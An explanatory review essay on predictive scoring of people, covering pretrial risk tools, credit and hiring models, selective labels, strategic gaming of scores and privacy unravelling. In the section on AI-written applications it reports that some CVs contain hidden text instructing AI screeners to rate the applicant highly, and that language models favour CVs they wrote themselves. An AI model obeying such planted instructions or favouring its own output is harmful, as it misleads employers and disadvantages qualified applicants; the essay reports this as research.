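The PSA has been worst at predicting violence. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that courts across the United States have found the PSA's violence flag unreliable. In Multnomah County, Oregon, officials calculate the flag but don't show it to judges.

The PSA is better at predicting missed hearings and new arrests. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico court districts. Among released defendants, 90% of those in the lowest-risk group for missing court attended, compared with 48.5% in the highest. In the lowest-risk group for new arrests, 92% avoided a new arrest or charge, compared with about 60% in the highest. These differences are large, but most people in the highest-risk group for new arrests were not arrested or charged again.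 Ferguson and colleagues (2021) studied the county that contains Albuquerque and found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed hearings and new arrests, and 0.57 for violence.

Other tools have similar results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites reviews that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of tools used in sentencing. Few of these studies reported calibration, so it is often unclear whether the predicted outcome occurs for about 20% of the people scored at 20% risk. PATTERN, which US federal prisons use to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, is one of the better performers. *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for it. The first external validation, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), also found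 it highly predictive.

More complicated models haven't consistently improved on these results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because the usual inputs, such as age, criminal history and pending charges, are few and simple, which leaves little for machine learning to find.

Lenders publish less about their accuracy than courts do. In 2020, Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases on credit from a German online shop. A credit bureau's score predicted default with an AUC of 0.68, and simple facts such as the customer's type of device and email provider did about as well. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.74. Wang and colleagues report that FICO found complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than regression, and chose regression because people could interpret it. Training data from an economic boom include few borrowers who lost their jobs, and Wang and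 colleagues quote the online lender Upstart's warning that its models may not stay accurate in a bad economy.

For job performance, Wang and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's interview models. These compare well with the bail tools' figures, but the target varies by job: sales for a sales representative, staying a year for a flight attendant, client ratings for a tutor. A high AUC for tutors shows that the model can predict which tutors clients will like, but those may not be the best teachers. Vendors' own figures can also be too optimistic. The healthcare company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a sepsis prediction tool, and outside researchers later measured 0.63.

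### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Almost all of these results come from people the decision-maker accepted, because lenders and courts never learn how the others would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

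In our example, the lender refuses the twenty riskiest applicants and later checks its model on the other eighty. The model's AUC is 0.67 among those eighty, but it would be 0.76 among all one hundred. The model looks worse than it is because the lender has already removed the people who were easiest to identify as risky.

The error can also lead a model to underestimate risk. Suppose a loan officer approves three applicants with a 50% estimated risk because each has a letter confirming a well-paid new job, and all three repay. The letters aren't in the database. A new model trained on the lender's records would learn that people with this score always repay, and the lender might then approve many more of them without asking for a letter. Wang and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A model learned that asthma patients were at lower risk of returning to hospital, but this was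 because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment reduced the risk.

Retraining on more accepted applicants doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which everyone the model accepts has the good outcome, so each round of data appears to confirm the model, and retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed. Testing lending models on approved applicants also systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

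A lender can reduce the problem by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults. Courts cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random, but they often assign cases to judges at random, and some judges release more people than others. Researchers can use those differences to estimate what the defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

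### Can a model read personality?

Tests of inferred personality have to establish whether the same person gets the same result twice and whether the result is related to the person's conduct. Some commercial products have failed the first test. In 2022, Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two tools that estimate personality from CVs and online profiles, and found substantial instability in both. Crystal often gave the same CV different personality scores depending on whether it received a PDF or plain text.

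Models can predict better with more data. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for judgments by people who knew them. But an employer rarely has hundreds of an applicant's likes, and the questionnaire answers only weakly predict job performance. A 2022 reanalysis by Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at 0.19, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

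Faces contain a little information about how people describe themselves. In 2020, Kachur and colleagues trained a model on selfies from about 12,000 volunteers who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The average correlation between the model's predictions and the questionnaire scores was 0.24. Given two random people, the model could tell which had the higher score on a trait about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which makes it a poor basis for rejecting a job applicant.

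In 2025, Guenzel and colleagues applied this kind of model to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and found that the inferred traits helped predict pay and seniority. This is evidence that faces predict careers, but it doesn't establish that the model measured personality. Employers see faces too, and if they promote people who look confident, a model that detects a confident look will predict promotion even if the look is unrelated to their behaviour.

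### Predicting the course of a life

Part of the difficulty may be that the outcomes themselves are hard to predict. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 US families, collected between a child's birth and age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best of 160 models had an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

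These scores are on a different scale from AUC, so a score well below 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a worse prediction. The loan model in our example has an AUC of 0.76 but an R² of only 0.17. A lender with thousands of customers can find a ranking useful even if it explains little about why one borrower defaults and another doesn't.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues got a similar result in October 2026 from a much larger test with the same survey. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the winning model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a regression with a single input. The most predictable outcomes included the child's height, household income and whether the parents were married to each other, most of which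 change slowly. Bail and credit tools have a similar advantage, because they use past missed hearings or payments to predict further ones over a couple of years.

The Cantrell results come from about 2,100 families, so a shortage of data might explain them. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which researchers used government records on the whole population to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. A fine-tuned language model did no better than older methods, and training on more than about 100,000 cases made little difference.

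A survey of only 1,382 people produced better predictions, largely because it asked whether they intended to have children. Lenders and courts can't easily rely on stated intentions, since everyone who wants a loan will say they intend to repay it.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and concluded that this chance explained only some of the errors. The rest could come from missing information, inadequate methods or other kinds of chance, so the result doesn't prove that the best models have reached a limit.

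### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues identify limited accuracy as one of seven flaws in predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight with especially serious consequences, including COMPAS, HireVue and Upstart.

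| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A model correctly predicts that a student will leave college, but the student is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't help. |
| The target differs from what matters | A health system wants to find the sickest patients, but its model predicts their costs. |
| The training data don't match the people scored | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it. |
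| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant nearly matches COMPAS, which had access to 137. |
| Performance differs between groups | If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score can't give them equal false positive rates. |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores that defendants couldn't correct. |
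| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age. |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, though they ask for less justification when the stakes are low, as with travel advertisements. Much of the evidence is indirect, partly because companies disclose little. Still, the developers market their products as accurate, efficient and fair, so it seems reasonable to require them to prove it.

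The best reply is that somebody will make the decision anyway, and a human judge may predict worse than the score. Judges don't see what jailed defendants would have done either, and they too can mistake an arrest record for a measure of crime. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy and biased, and that the lack of a better alternative could make a system legitimate. They suggest alternatives such as published eligibility rules or a lottery among qualified applicants, but concede that a lottery may not suit bail. The comparison with judges therefore matters a great deal for bail.

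### Algorithms against people

In the best-known early comparison, algorithms had no clear advantage over people. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to predict from short descriptions which defendants would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, while the COMPAS algorithm was right 65% of the time.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but it depended on the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely find out so quickly. About half of the defendants had also reoffended, so people who expected the worst weren't far off. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, for which the base rate was 11%, and gave no feedback, participants' accuracy fell to 60%, while COMPAS reached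 89%. (Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89%, so this says more about people's tendency to overestimate risk than about COMPAS.)

The ranking test is more informative. In one set of cases with fuller descriptions, the half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, compared with 74% for the half that an established risk tool ranked riskiest.

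Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York bail cases. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and simulated jailing the riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

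This is strong evidence that a good model can predict better than many judges. Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. But replacing every decision with the algorithm's recommendation was an improvement only under some assumptions about the judges' goals. The New York algorithm also existed only in simulation, and its results don't carry over to the simpler tools that courts use.

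The PSA did worse than judges in one such comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw PSA recommendations in some cases but not in others. Seeing them did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, and that the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than judges did. The New York study is therefore a better answer to Wang and colleagues' objection about accuracy than to their objection that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

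A judge who overrules a score may know something that the score leaves out, or may be making a mistake. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that only a small fraction of judges in one US city outperformed the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which were a weak predictor of misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative.

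In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to be more lenient with married or employed defendants and harsher with Black defendants. The tool's influence on sentences also declined over time.

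## Do people game the score or improve?

People often change their behaviour once they know a score depends on it. Suppose a borrower owes $3,000 on a credit card, and the issuer reports balances to the credit bureau on the last day of the month. Just before that date, a friend lends the borrower $3,000 to clear the card, and a few days later the borrower runs the debt up again to repay the friend. The score rises, but the borrower is no more likely to repay a new loan. This is *gaming*, which means changing the model's inputs without changing the quality the model is meant to measure. If the borrower instead works extra shifts and clears the debt for good, the issuer reports the same zero balance, but this is *improvement*, a change in the quality itself, and the higher score is deserved.

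### The scoring game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between a decision-maker and the people it judges. Its example is based on the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school chose pupils by how many books their parents owned, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books".

The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule. Each person sees the rule and can change their features, at a cost. Someone with features x picks new features x′ to make

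value of the decision at x′ − cost of moving from x to x′

as large as possible. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly according to their original features, so all change counts as gaming in this version.

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people with a real score of at least 600. The loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $5 to fake, so an applicant will fake up to 40 points to get it. If the lender sets its threshold at 600, people with real scores between 560 and 600 will fake the points they lack. If the lender anticipates this and sets the threshold at 640, faking is worthwhile only for people with real scores above 600, and the lender gets the customers it wanted.

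Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from data when the cost of gaming has a simple structure. Owning books is an example, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For arbitrary costs, even finding a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

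### Who pays for a stricter rule

The lender's solution costs its good customers money. Someone with a real score of 610 would have got the loan without spending anything if nobody gamed, but must now spend $150 to fake another 30 points. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average minimum cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker can't use a stricter threshold to regain accuracy lost to gaming without increasing this burden. They also note that creditworthy Americans already do artificial things for the sake of their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period.

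The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their features. Suppose each point costs one group of applicants $10 instead of $5, because they have less spare cash or no one to advise them. An applicant in this group with a real score of 610 would have to spend $300 to get a loan worth $200, so they would give up and the lender would lose a good customer. Lowering the threshold to 620 would solve the problem for this group, but it would also let in applicants from the other group with real scores as low as 580.

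*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) criticises earlier models for assuming that everyone can game equally well, which made gaming look easy to correct for. Separately, Milli and colleagues find that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the decision-maker becomes more accurate. They recommend a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is best for the decision-maker. The right threshold depends on how much the extra accuracy is worth, and a lender has little reason to consider the burden on applicants.

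### Cheap and costly features

A decision-maker can also reduce gaming by choosing features that are hard to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model this for decisions that vary by degree, such as the size of a payment. The decision is a weighted sum, α + β·x, where x lists the person's features and β their weights. Changing the features from their natural level x to x* costs the person ½(x* − x)ᵀC(x* − x), where the matrix C records how costly each feature is to change. Under this formula, the first fake text message costs almost nothing and each further one costs a little more than the last.

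The person keeps going until one more unit of change costs as much as it earns. That happens when C(x* − x) = β, which gives

x* = x + C⁻¹β

If changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing another, each feature simply moves by its weight divided by its cost.

Suppose a lender gives applicants a discount of $2 for each text they send in a week and $2 for each different person who rings them. Texts are easy to fake, but calls from other people are harder to arrange.

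| Feature | Weight (β) | Cost (c) | Change (β/c) | Extra discount | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | $2 | 0.1 | 20 more | $40 | $20 |
| People who ring | $2 | 2 | 1 more | $2 | $1 |

If all applicants had these costs, everyone's discount would rise by $42. The lender could subtract $42 from the constant α and still tell applicants apart as well as before, although each of them would have wasted $21. Differences between applicants are the main problem, because someone who finds faking twice as easy gains $84 instead of $42, and the lender mistakes this person for a better borrower.

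The lender can limit the damage by putting less weight on texts. If each text adds $0.50 to the discount, a quarter of the original weight, the applicant fakes only five, which adds $2.50 instead of $40. The distortion falls to a sixteenth because the applicant fakes fewer texts and each one counts for less. A standard model wouldn't make this change, since its training data come from a time when nobody had a reason to send pointless texts.

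An exception is when the people who are best at gaming the score also tend to be the best borrowers, perhaps because both require being organised. Gaming then helps the lender identify good borrowers, and the lender may do better by putting more weight on the features that can be faked.

### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. Digital lenders in Kenya base small-loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, and the researchers built a similar app. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so the app paid rewards instead.

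The app recorded more than a thousand facts about each person's phone use, including calls, texts, battery levels and location. In some weeks, it paid people the same amount whatever they did, so the researchers could see how people normally behaved. In other weeks, it paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example three Kenyan shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers estimated C from how much people responded to these payments.

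Texts were the easiest to fake. The researchers estimated that making extra calls was about 14 times as hard as sending the same number of extra texts, and receiving extra calls about 30 times as hard. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The main test offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they were, for instance, high earners. Other versions rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or a manipulation-robust one, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. When they disclosed it, they gave people a formula in plain words and sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

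Before anyone had a reason to fake their behaviour, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts than other people. The standard rule therefore added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text, plus another 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

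The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what they would have received if the app had known the truth about them. These are the averages across all the versions:

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The standard rule performed 23% worse when disclosed than when kept secret. A disclosed robust rule performed 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule and 11% worse than its own secret version. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance, although it could be for the income version alone. The percentages are less certain than they look, and they changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported losses of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023)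 reported 17% and 6%.

Among people who saw a rule, about 75% of the measured changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among people who had to guess. Under the standard income rule, the formula predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035). People who saw the rule sent about 17 fewer, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

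The experiment probably overstates how much a robust rule would help elsewhere, because the researchers chose outcomes for which the two rules differed noticeably. The rules were also weak, since ten facts about phone use together explained less than 3% of the variation in income. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence, because the researchers applied their rules to real people who stood to gain from fooling them, while most work on the subject is theoretical.

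The study provides evidence only about gaming. Participants had no opportunity to improve, because making more phone calls could not turn them into high earners within a week.

### When a rule leads people to improve

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can get people to put effort into improving. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet.

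Suppose an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds three points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds two points to each. If only the test counts, a student who cares only about the grade will cheat. If the test and homework count equally, the student will study, even though studying raises each mark more slowly, because an hour of studying adds four points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds three.

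This stops working if studying is too slow. Suppose an hour of it adds only one point to each mark. A student could then replace three hours of studying with one hour of cheating and one of copying, get the same marks and have an hour to spare. No choice of weights can prevent that. For this example, the teacher can get students to study only if

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's) ≥ 1

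The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 + 1/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for any number of actions and features. They also show that if any rule that never penalises better marks can get people to make the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

This result is a reason to score people on several features that the same good conduct would improve. A borrower can fake a low card balance for a day, but paying bills comfortably each month tends to lower balances, prevent missed payments and reduce the need for new credit.

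Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the decision-maker knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show how hard that can be to find out. They imagine a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may just be more likely to contribute. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skill only in the first.

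Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule produces as

average true quality after people respond to the rule − average true quality before

The rule encourages improvement if the result is positive, and gaming otherwise. Designing rules with a positive result is provably at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. The owner of a model that predicts very well from past records may therefore still not know what to reward.

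A score can lead people to improve even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome, depending on how people would change those features. A high exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet exams get people to study because learning the material is often the easiest way to raise the mark.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes a decision-maker who learns which features matter by watching what happens when people change them. For example, the software company could reward open-source work for a year and check whether the new contributors turned out to be better engineers. The company would need a good measure of engineering skill, and some applicants would have spent a year on work that did them no good.

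### People who can do both

Most real applicants can either game the score or improve, and their choice depends partly on how close they are to the threshold. Suppose a loan is worth $200 to two applicants, one just below the threshold and the other far below it. Either could spend $80 to improve enough to qualify, or $20 to try to fake the difference. Faking works 80% of the time for the first applicant but only 30% for the second, who has more to fake.

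| | Just below the threshold | Far below |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from faking | 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 | 0.3 × $200 − $20 = $40 |
| Gain from improving | $200 − $80 = $120 | $200 − $80 = $120 |

The applicant who nearly qualifies will fake, and the other will improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that, in every version of its model, people close to the threshold choose gaming, which is cheap but risky, over improvement, which is expensive but certain. If improvement is expensive enough, nobody chooses it, and at $190 both of our applicants would fake.

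In this model, moving the threshold changes who games the score but not the general pattern, which depends on how much each option costs and how well it works. The lender would do better to check documents. If checks cut the first applicant's chance of getting away with faking from 80% to 60%, the expected gain from faking falls to $100, and this applicant improves too.

A longer relationship can have the same effect. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming has to be repeated. If our near-miss applicant expects to need two loans, improving once is worth $320, compared with $280 for faking twice. This favours credit scores based on years of payments, since pretending to pay on time for several years is much the same as paying on time.

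### Guessing what an AI wants

These models mostly assume that people know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead allows for people who, like most job applicants, don't fully understand the rule or what would make them better candidates.

People who don't know the scoring rule respond to what they think it is. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, comparing people who believed an AI would assess them with people who expected a human assessor. Those who expected an AI stressed their analytical traits and played down their intuition and emotions. The researchers attribute this "AI assessment effect" to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than human assessors do.

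The belief may be wrong about any particular system, so an employer looking for warm, intuitive carers could make its applicants seem less suitable by telling them that an AI will read their answers. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, as it did with the texts. But applicants probably differ in how strongly they hold the belief and how well they can act on it. The studies measured how people present themselves, so they don't show how much worse the resulting hires would be.

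### Applications written by AI

Language models have made it possible to produce a well-written application with almost no effort. A letter tailored to the job used to show that the applicant had at least read the advert and spent some time on a reply. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the introduction of a tool that drafts such letters on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. Workers with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and they got more callbacks. But after the tool was introduced, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs.

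In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to estimate who loses when letters stop being informative. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, and these workers were more likely to finish the job. In a simulated market where letters carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the market model, but their direction is what one would expect if letters had helped able workers stand out.

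Help with writing isn't always gaming. In an earlier experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) gave some of them software that corrected the writing in their CVs. Employers hired these people 8% more often and were no less satisfied with their work. Employers had probably been passing over good workers because of bad spelling. Correcting it made the CV a better guide to the person, whereas a letter that shows interest the applicant doesn't have misleads the employer.

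Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Knowing which model an employer uses doesn't show that an applicant is good at the job, so this advantage is gaming rather than improvement, even if the applicant doesn't intend it.

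Some applicants try to game the score. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI. Human readers can't see this text, which may contain extra keywords or an instruction to rate the applicant highly.

Employers can respond by giving more weight to signals that are still hard to fake, such as supervised tests and work histories. The robust rule in Kenya follows the same logic, but relying on work histories disadvantages newcomers who have none.

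### Secrecy or disclosure

Many firms keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, and retrain the model when behaviour changes anyway. The Kenya experiment suggests that secrecy works fairly well against ordinary users, who mostly failed to guess what the app was rewarding. It works less well against people who make a business of gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

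Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from the decisions it produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. A secret rule also gives honest people little help in improving. A borrower who doesn't know that high card balances count against them won't pay the balances down to raise their score.

But disclosing the formula can be expensive when the features are easy to alter. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 draft cites Camacho and Conover's study of a Colombian welfare programme. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

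The risk of disclosing a rule therefore depends largely on what the rule measures. Courts can publish the PSA's formula without much risk of gaming, since a defendant can't erase a conviction or a missed hearing. A lender that relies on text messages has more to lose, though it could limit the loss with a robust rule. It might not need a large experiment to design one. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how easily Kenyans could change various phone habits. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but a rule based on them still did much better than the standard one in a simulation of the income test, though it made almost no difference for intelligence.

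A decision-maker can also disclose only part of how a score works. FICO tells the public roughly how much each category counts but not the exact formula. The case for disclosure is strongest for behaviour that people can usefully change. A borrower who learns that late payments count can start paying on time. In Kenya, one of the best predictors was the phone's average battery level, and a borrower who learned that could keep the phone charged without becoming any more likely to repay.

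## What happens to people who have no record or refuse to be watched?

A lender that relies on credit reports can miss good borrowers. Someone may have paid the rent on time for ten years and never owed money, yet have no credit file. This person has low *legibility*, meaning that little of their conduct appears in records a model can read, so the lender has to judge them by the average for people without files. In the earlier example, the lender broke even at a default risk of 20%. If people without files default slightly more often than that, the lender will refuse them all, including those whose own risk is 5%. Low-risk people without files therefore have a reason to create a record even if they don't need to borrow.

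### People without a usable credit file

About one in eight US adults had no usable credit score in December 2020. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, put the share with no credit record at 2.7%, or 7 million people. Another 9.8%, about 25 million, had a record that a common scoring model couldn't score, because it showed no recent activity or contained too little information. (Other models can score some of them.)

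The paper also corrects a widely cited estimate that 11% of adults had no record in 2010. The original data left out records that contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection, and the corrected figure is 5.8%. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* quotes a banking lobbyist who compared the number of people without records to the number with a fear of flying. But the correction mostly moved people from having no record to having one that couldn't produce a score, so the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%.

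The usual way to get a credit record is to borrow. Many people take out a credit card they don't need, make small purchases and pay the bill each month. Others use a credit-builder loan, in which the lender keeps the money in a locked account until the borrower has paid all the instalments. With either method, someone who misses a payment may end up with a bad record instead of none.

Tenants can also have their rent payments reported to a credit bureau. If a landlord reports only on-time payments, tenants who sometimes pay late can look the same as tenants who never do. Lenders still use some older scoring models that don't count rent payments.

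A lender can learn more if an applicant gives it access to a current account, where it can see income, regular bills and how often the balance runs out. At the German online shop mentioned earlier, facts from outside the credit file predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score, which suggests that lenders could recognise some reliable borrowers who have no file. The finding doesn't show that those borrowers would be better off. Applicants also give up a lot of privacy, since bank statements may show where they shop, which doctor they pay and whether they gamble.

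### Why silence becomes a bad sign

When reliable people create records, the average risk among those who still have none rises. This gives the next most reliable people a stronger reason to create records too. Economists call this process unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the basic result to papers by Viscusi, Milgrom and Grossman from 1978 to 1981.

Suppose five drivers know their own risk but the insurer doesn't. Their expected claims are $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. A driver can reveal a complete driving record and pay a premium equal to their own expected claims. The insurer charges each of the others the average for the drivers who stay silent. (For simplicity, the insurer has no expenses and makes no profit.)

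| Drivers still silent | Price of silence | Next to reveal | Saving from revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $600 | The $200 driver | $400 |
| Four | $700 | The $400 driver | $300 |
| Three | $800 | The $600 driver | $200 |
| Two | $900 | The $800 driver | $100 |
| One | $1,000 | Nobody | – |

By the end, the insurer knows everyone's risk, because only the riskiest driver has any reason to withhold their record. The drivers pay $3,000 in total throughout, so the two safest gain what the two riskiest lose. The $800 driver saves $100 by voluntarily revealing their record, but would have paid only $600 if nobody had revealed anything.

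Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, criticises privacy laws that aim to give people control over their data, because people with that control can trade their data for discounts, and each person who does so makes refusal more suspicious. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León said, "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

### Where the argument fails

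The argument depends on the assumptions that revealing the record has no drawback for the driver and that the insurer can verify it. Suppose instead that each driver would accept a monitor only if it saved them more than $150. The first three still reveal their records, but the $800 driver would save only $100 and stays silent. The two riskiest drivers then pay $900 each, and the insurer can't tell them apart.

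Bertomeu and colleagues point out that a cost doesn't always stop the unravelling. If the riskiest driver had expected claims of $10,000 instead of $1,000, staying silent together would cost the last two drivers $5,400 each. The driver with expected claims of $800 would accept a monitor to avoid that.

Bertomeu and colleagues' main interest is in costs that differ between people and that outsiders can't observe. Applied to insurance, their model says that a driver reveals if

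price of silence − price with a record ≥ the driver's own cost of being watched

and the price of silence is the average expected claims of everyone for whom this is false. Suppose the safest driver would need to save $500 to accept a monitor, while the others don't mind being watched. The $400 and $600 drivers reveal, leaving the $200, $800 and $1,000 drivers silent at an average of $667. The $800 driver now has no reason to reveal. The safest driver pays $467 more than their own expected claims, and this protects the two riskiest drivers, because their silence could also be a dislike of being watched.

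The process can also stop if some people have nothing to reveal and can't prove it. A bank customer newly arrived from abroad may have no local transactions to share, while another may be hiding a run of overdrafts. If the bank can't tell them apart, silence is weaker evidence of risk.

It can also stop because buyers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. Before nutrition labels were required in the United States, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones didn't. Shoppers couldn't easily tell whether an unlabelled dressing was slightly fattier than the labelled ones or far worse. Social norms matter too. When US colleges made SAT scores optional, some women and Black applicants withheld respectable scores, possibly because they considered the test unfair.
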